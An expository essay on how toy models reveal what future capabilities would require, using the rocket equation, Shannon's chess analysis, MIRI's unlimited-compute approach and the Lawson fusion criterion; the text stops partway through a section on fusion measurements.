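# Using toy models to work out what a future capability would require and cause

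## What a toy model of a future capability is

A toy model of a future capability is a deliberately simplified description of something that nobody can yet build. Researchers use such models to work out in advance what the capability would require and cause. Spaceflight is the classic case, because theorists had derived its main requirements decades before the first satellite. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) give two more examples in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*: Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before the machines existed, and since the 1980s researchers have been devising algorithms for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. Muehlhauser and Hibbard call this work exploratory engineering, engineer Eric Drexler's term for analysing designs that known science allows but current tools cannot build.

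"Toy model" is a neutral technical term. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) applies it to models that represent only a few causes, rest on assumptions their makers know to be false, and still refer to some phenomenon in the world. An assumption known to be false is called an *idealisation*. Some idealisations leave out a real influence, as when an astronomer computes the Earth's orbit as if the Earth and the Sun were alone. Others misrepresent something the model includes, as when an economist assumes that people are perfectly rational. Simplicity and idealisation both come in degrees, and a climate model that only a computer can solve is far from being a toy model. A toy model is simple enough that one person can hold all of it in mind and see why it gives the answer it does.

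A *capability* is something a technology can do, described by its result rather than by a particular machine. Putting one tonne into orbit around the Earth is a capability, and a three-stage hydrogen rocket is one design for achieving it. A *requirement* is a condition that must hold, or a quantity that must be available, before the capability can exist. A requirement that every possible design must meet is a *necessary condition*. For example, anything that is to stay in a low orbit must travel at about 8 km per second, regardless of how it got there. A *design estimate* is the amount of resources one particular design would need, and a better design may need less. A *side effect* is a consequence of the capability that is not its purpose, such as people floating when they are in orbit.

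### A worked example: the rocket equation

In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky started from the goal of getting instruments, and perhaps people, above the atmosphere, then considered three ways to do it. He ruled out balloons at once, because a balloon needs air to float in.

Ignoring air resistance, a cannon must fire a shell at a speed of √(2gh) for it to reach height h, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the shell accelerates evenly along a barrel of length L, everything inside the shell weighs h/L + 1 times as much as usual while it does so. Tsiolkovsky imagined a barrel as tall as the Eiffel Tower, 300 m, and a target height of 300 km. The factor is then 1,001, so a one-kilogram instrument presses on its support with the weight of about a tonne. Reducing the factor to ten would require a barrel more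 than 33 km long.

That left the rocket, which carries its propellant along and can gain speed gradually. Tsiolkovsky first placed it in empty space, with no air and no gravity. Suppose that a rocket of mass m burns a small amount of propellant, dm, and expels it backwards at speed u. Conservation of momentum gives the rest of the rocket a small gain in speed, dv, such that m × dv = u × dm. Adding up these gains from ignition to burnout yields the rocket equation:

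velocity gain = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The starting mass includes the propellant, and the final mass is what remains once the propellant is gone, including the payload, tanks and engines. Engineers call the starting mass divided by the final mass the mass ratio. The logarithm appears because the propellant that burns early has to push all the propellant still in the tanks. Each doubling of the mass ratio therefore adds only the same amount of speed, about 0.7 times the exhaust speed.

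Reaching low orbit takes a velocity gain of about 9.4 km/s, according to the online calculator *The Rocket Equation*. Most of this is orbital speed, and the rest is lost to air resistance and gravity during the climb. Rearranging the rocket equation gives the mass ratio needed for each exhaust speed.

| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio needed for 9.4 km/s | Propellant as a share of starting mass |
|---|---|---|
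| 1 km/s | about 12,000 | 99.99% |
| 2 km/s | about 110 | 99.1% |
| 3 km/s | about 23 | 95.6% |
| 4.4 km/s | about 8.5 | 88.2% |
| 5.7 km/s | about 5.2 | 80.8% |

Kerosene engines have exhaust speeds of roughly 3 km/s, and hydrogen engines roughly 4.4 km/s. In *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, the astronaut Don Pettit writes that a rocket ready for orbit is 85 to 90 percent propellant and less than 2 percent payload. The table, calculated with one line of algebra, roughly agrees. This is partly luck, since real launchers drop hardware on the way up and often mix engines with different exhaust speeds.

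The 5.7 km/s in the last row is Tsiolkovsky's own figure. He assumed that all the heat from burning hydrogen and oxygen turned into motion of the exhaust. No real engine achieves that, and he knew of no chemical reaction that released more energy for its weight, so the figure is an upper limit. At that speed, propellant weighing three times as much as the rest of the rocket is almost enough to reach orbit, and six times is almost enough to leave the Earth for good. He was too optimistic, because with a hydrogen engine and the losses of a real ascent, reaching orbit takes propellant weighing about seven and a half times as much as the rest of the rocket. But he wanted to know whether the ratio was three or three million, and an error of two and a half times doesn't change the answer.

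Tsiolkovsky then put gravity back into the model and found that the engine has to push harder than the rocket weighs. If the two are equal, the rocket only hovers. A rocket carrying six times its own mass in propellant would hover for nearly 19 minutes and then, in his words, "fall like a stone". The harder the engine pushes, the less speed the rocket loses to gravity. With a push of ten times its weight, it loses only a tenth of its speed, but a 70 kg traveller would feel as if they weighed 700 kg for almost two minutes, and Tsiolkovsky thought they would have to lie immersed in liquid.

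### What Tsiolkovsky could conclude, and what he could not

The first lesson was that a rocket needs energetic fuel. Exhaust speed is in the exponent of the formula for the mass ratio, so a fuel with a modestly higher exhaust speed saves a great deal of mass. According to EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel*, Tsiolkovsky concluded that the black powder used in rockets at the time would not get them to space, and he turned to liquid propellants.

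Staging, which means dropping parts of the rocket once they are empty, follows from the same equation plus one fact about hardware. Suppose that tanks and engines make up a tenth of the mass of a loaded rocket stage. The mass ratio of a single-stage rocket can then never exceed ten, even with no payload. At an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, that gives 6.9 km/s, well short of orbit. The same hardware can reach orbit if two stages supply 4.7 km/s each and the lower one is dropped when empty. The whole rocket then weighs roughly 70 times its payload. The single-stage figure was only an estimate for one design, and anyone who had treated it as a necessary condition would have wrongly concluded that such engines could not reach orbit.

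The 1903 paper does not include staging, which Tsiolkovsky worked out later in "Cosmic Rocket Trains", dated to 1929 in his *Selected Works* (2006). Staging does not remove the exponential. New Horizons left for Pluto on a multi-stage rocket, and Shortt (2017) gives the probe's mass as 478 kg out of a launch mass of about 570,000 kg, which is less than 0.1%.

Tsiolkovsky's equation has no term for a date, a price or a failure rate, so he could not derive any of them from it. He called the rocket "relatively cheap" compared with a giant cannon but gave no figure, and he admitted that the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had given it. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957 (*Pioneers of Rocket Technology*, 1965), 54 years after the paper, but the equation would also have been consistent with a launch in 1930 or 2100.

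### Four kinds of conclusion

A toy model can support the conclusion that a future capability is impossible, that it is possible, that it would require a certain amount of resources, or that it would have certain effects. Each conclusion has a different burden of proof.

To show that something is impossible, the modeller has to rule out every design, in practice by finding a necessary condition that none can meet. Tsiolkovsky's case against the balloon has this form. His case against the cannon is weaker than it looks, because mechanics gives only the factor of 1,001. He judged separately that no instrument could withstand it, and sturdier instruments would overturn that judgement for cargo, though not for people.

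Showing that something is possible takes only one design that works, even if it is not a good one. In *Rockets in Planetary Space* (1923), the German-speaking rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth set out to show that space rockets were possible, without describing any one model in detail. He saw no need to calculate a rocket's exact altitude if he could show that it met the minimum demands. He also claimed that such rockets might become profitable within a few decades, but he made this claim conditional on the state of the economy. His claims that they could climb above the atmosphere and stay there needed no such condition because they rested on physics.

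A toy model of a future capability first estimates the physical resources the capability would require, such as tonnes of propellant. Estimating its price also requires assumptions about wages, factories and demand. Unless an estimate follows from a condition that every design must meet, it applies only to one design, and a better design may need less.

We can find a capability's side effects by asking what else must be true if it exists. Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that once a rocket's engine stops, a person inside weighs nothing, and even the most sensitive spring balance would register no load. This side effect occurs because the craft and everything in it fall together, so it holds for any spacecraft coasting with its engine off, whoever builds it.

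### How the method differs from its neighbours

Someone forecasting high-altitude research in 1903 could also have extrapolated from the records set by unmanned balloons, which had carried instruments to about 22 km. Extrapolating a trend gives a date, which the rocket equation cannot do. But a trend contains no mechanism, so the forecaster could not have learned from it that balloons cannot rise above the air, or that another machine might go higher.

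A scenario is a story about a sequence of events, such as who builds the rocket, who objects and what happens next. It can include politics and accidents that no equation covers, but a reader can find it convincing without being able to say which assumption it depends on. In a toy model, a critic can inspect every step from assumption to result, change one number and run the calculation again.

A prototype is a real device, so it tests everything at once and can reveal problems its builder never thought of. But building one requires most of the capability in question, so it comes late. In *Exploratory Engineering*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) writes that a design in ordinary engineering leads to a product, while a design in exploratory engineering leads to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce.

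### Can a model of something that does not exist teach anything?

Scientists usually test a model by comparing it with its target, the part of the world it stands for. A model of a future capability has no target yet, so its author may learn only about the model. Reutlinger and colleagues raise this doubt about toy models in general, asking why anyone should take them for more than "mathematized science fiction".

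Their answer depends on whether the model is embedded in a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun with a single planet is embedded, because Newtonian mechanics supplies the laws and shows how to remove the idealisations by adding the other planets one after another. Toy models without such a theory are autonomous. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of agents live on a grid, and each agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. The grid soon separates into blocks, although no agent wants a segregated city. The modeller has no confirmed theory of society for working out what would change if the model included income or ignorance of the neighbourhood. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that embedded models can explain how something actually comes about, provided the theory justifies the idealisations,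 while some autonomous models explain only how it could come about.

They wrote about planets and cities, which exist, but the distinction matters even more for things that don't. The rocket equation is an embedded model. In 1903 nobody could compare it with an orbital rocket, but conservation of momentum had passed two centuries of tests on other objects, and chemists had measured the heat of burning hydrogen. The tested theory makes up for much of the missing comparison. Tsiolkovsky also added gravity to the model, which is the same kind of step as adding another planet to a model of planetary motion.

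Philosophers also disagree about what such a model represents. Michael Weisberg, in *Simulation and Similarity* (2013), holds that hypothetical models strictly have no targets or, with more nuance, that their targets are possibilities. Verreault-Julien (2022), in *Representing Non-actual Targets*, objects that nobody can observe a possibility or measure how closely a model resembles one. He thinks most of these models are about the actual world. His example is a perpetual-motion machine that the physicist Richard Feynman analysed in his lectures, a ratchet that random molecular motion was supposed to turn. No such machine can exist, but the analysis teaches something about real heat engines, and patent examiners rely on the same physics when they reject inventors' designs. By the same reasoning, the rocket equation in 1903 was about gases, masses and fuels that already existed. This seems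 right about what the model represents, but it leaves open whether the model is correct, as Verreault-Julien says of an economic example he discusses.

The phrase "how-possibly explanation" comes from the philosopher of history William Dray, who used it in 1957 for accounts that explain how a surprising event, such as the fall of Rome, could have happened. Many philosophers since have treated these explanations as drafts that need evidence to become accounts of what really happened. *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) surveys the debate and separates two easily confused meanings of "possible". Something is epistemically possible if present knowledge does not rule it out, and objectively possible if the world itself allows it. The philosopher John Norton objects that the epistemic sense lets people call more things possible the less they know.

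In his paper, Tsiolkovsky used measurements and mechanics to show that hydrogen and oxygen hold enough energy to reach orbit. A few lines later, he offered readers the hope of fuels several times better, because undiscovered light elements, or the ether that physicists then believed filled space, might release vastly more energy. Nothing he knew ruled this out, but the ether turned out not to exist.

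The doubt still largely applies to autonomous models, although even these can be useful. Schelling's grid is a counterexample to the claim that segregation must come from racist attitudes, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Autonomous models can also serve as first drafts. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which agents meet in pairs, pool all their money and split it at random. A later version let the agents save some of their money, and it fitted the income data better. But economists could make that correction because they had income data to fit. A modeller who studies how an economy or a society would respond to a future capability has no data on that response until the capability arrives.

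## Stating the capability and choosing what to leave out

The first step in building a toy model of a future capability is to specify what the machine will receive, what it must produce, and how good the output has to be. The second step is to decide which real limits to ignore. Computer chess is a good case for learning both steps because people argued about it long before any machine could play well, and the outcome is now known.

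### Poe's argument that no machine could play chess

In the 1830s the showman Johann Nepomuk Mälzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess by itself. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published in the April 1836 issue of the Southern Literary Messenger, that there was a man inside the cabinet. He was right, and some of his evidence came from good observation. For example, he noticed a slight movement beneath the figure's left shoulder about two seconds before the arm moved. But he also gave two general arguments about machines, and both were wrong.

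In the first argument, reprinted on the website History of Information, Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but in chess the first move doesn't determine the second. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, the opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them. Poe thought this proved, with mathematical certainty, that a mind was directing the Turk.

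His second argument was that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a true machine "would always win". He thought that anyone who had found the principle by which a machine could play one game could extend it to win every game.

The first argument failed because Poe never wrote down what the machine would have to compute. He treated the opening move as the input and the rest of the game as the result, and he was right that one doesn't determine the other. But a chess machine only has to take the current position and produce one move. After the opponent replies, it does the same with the new position, so the opponent's choice only affects which input comes next. Some years later, Babbage reduced the problem to finding the best move in any given position, and concluded that an automaton could play any game of skill.

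### Shannon's input and result

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon supplied the model that Poe had lacked. The input is a position, which records where the pieces are, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects en passant captures), and how many moves ago someone last captured a piece or moved a pawn (since fifty moves without either makes a draw). The output is a move. Shannon defined a strategy as any process that gets from the position to the move.

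The one rule he ignored is that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. To apply it, the machine would have to receive the history of the game as well as the current position. Leaving the rule out does little harm, because the fifty-move rule still ends every game.

Shannon also had to say how well the machine should play. Legal chess is trivial, since a program can list the legal moves and pick one at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and generally won in four or five moves. Perfect chess, in which the machine never throws away a win or a draw, would take far too much computation. He aimed for a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player. The phrase "a machine that plays chess" covers all three capabilities, though their requirements are very different.

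### Searching every possible game

Suppose first that the computer has unlimited time. It lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards. A position is a win for White if it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a win for White, or if it is Black's turn and every move does. Repeating this step back to the current position identifies the best move without requiring any knowledge of good chess.

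Shannon then worked out how long the search would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give 30 × 30, or roughly 1,000, continuations. A typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side, so there are about 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need about 3 × 10^106 years to choose its first move, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years. Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is correct but much too low.

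He called the figure conservative because it assumes a game of forty moves, the point at which one player usually resigns. The machine would have to continue to checkmate, so the true number is even larger.

Still, 10^120 is an estimate for one method. Many lines of play pass through the same positions, and Shannon put the number of possible positions at only about 10^43. A machine that stored the result for each position instead of recomputing it could in principle need only about 10^43 steps. That is 10^77 times fewer steps, but at one step per microsecond they would take 3 × 10^29 years, which is still far too long to be useful.

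A shortcut might make even this search unnecessary. Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, has one. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Engineers had already built a machine that played perfect Nim this way. Shannon thought that chess probably had no such shortcut, because its rules are arbitrary and complicated, but he did not prove it.

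### Cutting the search short

Shannon next put the time limit back in. His machine looks only a few moves ahead and then estimates how good each resulting position is. In his example scoring function, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A king is worth 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The machine takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total.

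The machine then works backwards as before, using scores in place of wins and losses. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, White should choose the first.

A chess machine that looks three moves ahead for each side has to score about 10^9 positions. At a microsecond each, which Shannon called "very optimistic", one move would take more than 16 minutes. The machine would also play badly, because its search might stop in the middle of an exchange. It would then count the queen it had just captured but not the one it was about to lose.

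Shannon proposed two improvements. The machine should follow captures and checks until the position is quiet, and should not waste time on pointless moves. He believed that a computer with both could play a fairly strong game at about human speed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after the paper. By then programmers had added important ideas that were not in it, such as alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip lines of play that cannot change its choice.

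### What a solution with unlimited computing power shows

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Poe and Shannon to defend the study of programs that no real computer could run. In Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*, he argues that someone who cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power is confused about what the work consists of. Poe was in this position. Exhaustive search removes the confusion, because a machine can perform every step and the only remaining obstacle is the number of steps. It also gave Shannon the structure of his practical program, which searches the same tree of moves but stops early.

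The solution that assumed unlimited computing power could not show when a machine would play well, what resources it would need, or whether any practical method existed. Yudkowsky accepts this, and writes that a person with the unlimited solution might still be 47 years from a practical one.

His colleague Nate Soares applied the same test to AI in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares wrote that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program would have to locate carbon atoms in its model of the world, and keep locating them after new discoveries changed its understanding of physics.

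Yudkowsky expected progress on AI safety to come in the same order. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes an email in which he discusses how to build an AI that is indifferent to whether someone switches it off. He says researchers must first realise that this is an open problem, then solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and "much later" find a version that works in practice. He expected only the simple core of the first solution to survive.

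Soares supports the approach with historical examples, citing Turing's early theory of computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's work, which put probability theory on firm foundations that AI researchers later relied on. These are good examples, but Soares picked them because they succeeded, so they can't show how often the approach works. He and Yudkowsky later came to regard their own research on making AI safe as a failure.

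### Simplifications that err in one direction

Assuming unlimited computing power is a *one-sided simplification*, an idealisation that can bias the answer in only one direction. It cannot make a task harder because, as Soares told a critic, a machine with too much computing power need not use it all. Every program that runs on a real computer would also run on the unlimited one, so if no program succeeds on the unlimited computer, none succeeds on a real one. However, a program that succeeds on the unlimited computer may be impossible for any real computer to finish running.

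Turing, for example, proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. He allowed his imaginary machine unlimited time and memory, so the result also applies to machines that have less.

The same reasoning works in physics. Tsiolkovsky's model of a rocket in empty space left out air resistance and gravity, both of which make it harder to reach orbit from the ground. A rocket that could not gain enough speed in the model would certainly fail on a real launch, but one that could might still only hover.

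To show that something is possible, the modeller needs assumptions that make it harder than it really is. An engineer might assume weaker engines and heavier tanks than the ones on sale. If the rocket still reaches orbit in the calculation, it would also do so with the better parts.

| Aim | How to choose the assumptions | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the capability is impossible | Make them more generous than reality | Nothing follows yet | The real version fails too |
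| Show that the capability is possible | Make them harsher than reality | The real version works too | Nothing follows yet |

The same assumption can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Shannon could fairly assume a microsecond per position to show that a plain three-move search was too slow, but not to show that a computer could play chess at human speed. A model with optimistic assumptions about speed and pessimistic ones about memory can't show that a method would work or that it would fail, unless the modeller can show that one of the errors is too small to matter.

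Poe's second argument wrongly assumed that a real machine would have to play perfectly. A machine with unlimited time would do so, although even it could not win every game if chess is a draw with best play. But a machine with limited time can play well and still lose, so the Turk's defeats were not evidence of a man inside. Shannon made the same criticism more briefly, calling the argument a "non sequitur".

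When a model includes an opponent, a simplification that seems to affect only one side can affect both. If both chess players have unlimited intellect, neither gains an obvious advantage, and there is hardly any game left. Shannon imagined two such players looking at the board, after which either one resigns or one offers a draw and the other accepts.

### Leaving out the hard part

The usual mistake is to leave out what makes the task difficult. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an extreme case in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by talking to it. A computer with unlimited memory could pass by using a table that lists every possible conversation so far and a sensible reply to each. But even if each remark could be only one of 1,000 sentences, the table would need 10^60 entries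 for conversations of 20 remarks.

As Aaronson points out, the table works, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Modern chatbots hold long conversations without anything like such a table. To claim that every program must be as inefficient as the table, someone would have to show that no program can do much better. The table also didn't help anyone build chatbots, because someone would have to fill it with good replies, and producing good replies was the original problem.

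Critics of MIRI made a similar objection. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, one reader argued that assuming limitless computing power can lead researchers to study the wrong problem. A real agent must switch between rough and detailed models as its computing power allows, whereas an unlimited agent could work out everything from a single model of every atom. Another reader gave the example of simulating an infinite universe, where more computing power is a distraction because the practical solution is to calculate only what someone will see, as some video games do.

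In 2016, Soares answered reviewers who had raised related problems with one of MIRI's methods for reasoning about mathematical claims. One objected that the method would take exponential time to run. Soares replied that he was not looking for practical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning were uncomputable, meaning no program could carry them out exactly even with unlimited time, so even a very slow program was progress. Another pointed out that the method guaranteed good answers only eventually. With limited computing, it could still assign certainty to a claim it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing. Soares replied that he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not aiming for perfection.

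That is a fair defence of the work as theory, but it does not address the worry about a system that someone might run. The reviewers' objections also do not refute Yudkowsky's negative argument that if nobody can solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, cheaper hardware will not help. His approach is more doubtful when a solution that uses unlimited computing power is supposed to lead to a practical one. It did in chess, because searching part of the tree already gives a usable move, but a small part of Aaronson's table has no reply to most conversations.

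One way to avoid the mistake is to write the limit into the capability itself, for example by asking for a good move within three minutes. A modeller who wants to know what a capability requires has to include limits on time and memory, though a definition of intelligence may not need them. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) argues against putting such limits in the definition, since nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. In cognitive science, *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes a long tradition of explaining human thought by comparing it with the ideal solution to a problem, and then treats the need to use limited computation efficiently as part of what has to be explained.

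It also helps to remove the limits one at a time and see when the task becomes trivial. Shannon's paper contains the numbers for such a test. It describes an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master thought aloud while choosing a move and considered only 44 positions. A computer that spent a second on each position, a million times longer than Shannon allowed, could examine 44 of them in under a minute. Speed would therefore be no obstacle if the machine already knew which 44 positions to examine and how to judge them. That knowledge is most of what makes someone a chess master, so a modeller who took it for granted might wrongly conclude that master-level chess was within easy reach in 1950.

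## Deriving a requirement from a balance of gains and losses: fusion power

The most reliable way to derive a requirement is to list everything a system gains and loses, set the gains equal to the losses, and solve for what the designer has to achieve. Tsiolkovsky did a simple version of this when he compared an engine's push with the rocket's weight. The method works best for energy, because energy is conserved in every machine. Fusion power is a good example because its requirement dates from 1955 and experimenters have measured their progress against it since.

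Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they produce a neutron and a helium nucleus, called an alpha particle. The neutron carries 14.1 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and the alpha particle 3.5 MeV. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed, which requires extremely hot fuel. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei.

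The British engineer John Lawson worked among colleagues who were optimistic about building a reactor. He wanted to work out for himself how big the task was (Dooley, 2013, *Lawson's magic formula*). His report remained secret until 1957.

### Deriving the criterion

Consider a cubic metre of plasma containing n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, and n electrons. Fusion physicists measure its temperature, T, in thousands of electronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Each particle has an average energy of 3/2 × T, so the 2n particles together hold 3nT of heat. The *confinement time*, τ, is how long the plasma would take to lose that much heat at its current rate, so it loses 3nT/τ every second.

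The gain comes from the alpha particles. Neutrons have no electric charge and fly straight out, but alpha particles are charged, so a magnetic field or dense fuel can stop them, and they give their energy to the plasma. The number of reactions per second is n/2 × n/2 × R. Here R is the reaction rate coefficient, which combines the speed of the nuclei with their chance of fusing when they meet. Multiplying by the alpha particle's energy, E, gives the heating. If the plasma is to keep itself hot, the heating must at least equal the loss:

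(n²/4) × R × E = 3nT/τ

Dividing both sides by n and rearranging gives the requirement:

n × τ = 12T / (R × E)

At 10 keV, R is about 1.1 × 10^-22 m³/s, and E is 3,500 keV. The numerator is 120 keV, so density times confinement time must reach roughly 3 × 10^20 s/m³. A plasma with 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre would have to hold its heat for about three seconds.

This balance leaves out radiation. Electrons emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays carry energy away. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) subtracts this loss from the alpha heating in its full balance. At 10 keV the loss is about a ninth of the heating, which raises the requirement from 3.0 × 10^20 to 3.4 × 10^20. Combining the same formulas with standard reaction rates shows that the effect can be much bigger at other temperatures.

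| Temperature | Required n × τ without radiation (s/m³) | Required n × τ with radiation (s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 keV | 1.9 × 10^21 | no value is enough |
| 5 keV | 1.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^21 |
| 10 keV | 3.0 × 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^20 |
| 20 keV | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| 40 keV | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^20 |

At 4.3 keV, about 50 million degrees, radiation removes heat as fast as alpha particles supply it, so even a plasma that lost heat in no other way could only just sustain itself. Below that temperature, it would cool. Dooley describes radiation as a reason to keep the density low, but in this balance density doesn't change the ratio of alpha heating to radiation, because both grow with the square of the density.

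The lowest requirement, 1.6 × 10^20, occurs at about 26 keV. Designers of magnetic machines still aim for 10 to 20 keV because their magnets can hold only a limited pressure, and pressure is proportional to density times temperature.

### Why the criterion applies to every machine

The same equation covers both magnetic reactors and laser experiments, because the derivation does not refer to magnets, lasers or the size of the reactor. Lawson did not address how anyone would confine the plasma. ITER, an international magnetic reactor under construction in France, is supposed to hold about 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. In a successful laser experiment, the fuel is more than a hundred billion times denser and burns for less than a ten-billionth of a second.

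Most of the model's idealisations also make self-heating look easier than it is. Real plasmas contain impurities, which radiate more strongly than hydrogen, and an unequal mixture of deuterium and tritium reacts more slowly than an equal one. A plasma that falls short of the simple formula's requirement will therefore fall short of the real one too.

The formula makes two assumptions that don't hold for every design. The first is that nuclei and electrons have the same temperature and the usual spread of speeds. A plasma with hotter nuclei and cooler electrons would store less heat and radiate less, so it could work with a lower n × τ, although keeping the temperatures apart is difficult. The second is that the radiation escapes. In laser fusion, a dense shell of cold fuel traps most of the X-rays from the small hot spot where fusion starts, so the hot spot can start at about 4 keV, a temperature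 the table seems to rule out. The version without radiation is therefore better as a necessary condition for every design, since it has fewer exceptions, although the n × τ it requires is lower.

The criterion also applies to only one fuel. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a reactor burning deuterium and helium-3, which would produce fewer neutrons, would need at least 6.2 × 10^20 at a temperature of 106 keV.

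### Lawson's target was a gain of 2

*Ignition* is the point at which alpha heating covers all the losses, and most people who mention the Lawson criterion mean the condition for ignition. But Lawson was looking for the conditions for a useful reactor, and he settled on an energy gain of 2 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). The gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy supplied to heat the fuel.

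He imagined heating the fuel instantly, holding it at that temperature for a time τ with outside power, and letting all the alpha particles escape. The supplied energy comes out as heat along with the fusion energy, so each unit supplied yields 1 + gain units, where gain is the ratio of fusion energy to supplied energy. If a power station turns a third of this into electricity, it recovers the energy supplied when (1 + gain)/3 = 1, which gives a gain of 2.

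In Lawson's scheme, a pulse that just met the ignition condition would have a gain of about 5, because a fusion reaction releases about five times as much energy as its alpha particle carries. A gain of 2 is easier to reach than ignition because it requires only two-fifths of the product of density and duration, or about 1.2 × 10^20 at 10 keV.

However, the figure of 2 depends on the power station's efficiency. Wurzel and Hsu show that a plant that converted 95% of its output to electricity and returned power to the fuel with 90% efficiency could in principle produce surplus electricity at a gain of 0.5. Lawson's target therefore changes with the design, as does the number of components a quantum computer needs to break encryption. The ignition condition does not depend on the plant's efficiency.

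### Seventy years of measurements

Wurzel and Hsu collected results from dozens of machines. The early experiments were far too cold, and their n × τ was thousands of times too low.

| Experiment | Temperature | n × τ (s/m³) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, UK, 1957 | 0.09 keV | 1.0 × 10^16 | – |
| T-3, Soviet Union, 1969 | 0.3 keV | 6.8 × 10^16 | – |
| JET, UK, October 1997 | 28 keV | 1.7 × 10^19 | 0.63 |
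| NIF, US, February 2021 | 5.7 keV | 2.3 × 10^21 | 0.09 |
| NIF, US, August 2021 | 10.9 keV | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.69 |

When Lawson died in 2008, no experiment had reached his product at the required temperature, according to the obituary *Fusion Pioneer John Lawson Passes, Age 84* (2008). The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California did so on 8 August 2021. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, filling it with X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel.

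The August 2021 shot achieved ignition in the hot spot, and the burn began to spread into the colder fuel around it. The shot still released only 0.69 times as much energy as the lasers delivered, because very little laser energy gets into the fuel. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) puts the amount at about 20 kJ out of 2 MJ. The US National Academies had defined ignition differently, as a gain above 1, and NIF met that definition in December 2022 with a gain of 1.5.

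On 7 April 2025 NIF released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, credits improvements in the target and laser delivery; a similar target had previously given a gain of 2.4 (LLNL, 2026). The April 2025 gain was still the record in late November 2026, when the Russian-language article *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reported on the capsules. Their makers had replaced a sharp-edged layer of tungsten in the shell with one with gradual edges, so that less of the shell mixed with the fuel.

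No magnetic fusion machine has ignited yet. JET, a European tokamak (a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets), set a record in 2023 by producing 69 MJ of fusion energy over several seconds, but its gain was only 0.37.

Many charts of fusion progress plot the triple product, which is density times confinement time times temperature. This single number is convenient but can mislead, because a designer can trade density against confinement time but cannot make up for a low temperature with more of either. In 2018, the MagLIF experiment reached a triple product that would correspond to a gain of 1 in a magnetic machine at about 20 keV, but its fuel was at 2.6 keV, far too cold to perform that well. For laser fusion, the triple product stops being useful after ignition, because the fuel that burns best also blows itself apart soonest.

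### A threefold correction

The February 2021 shot in the table seems to contradict the criterion. At 5.7 keV the formula without radiation requires about 9 × 10^20. The shot didn't ignite, even though it reached 2.3 × 10^21, more than twice as much.

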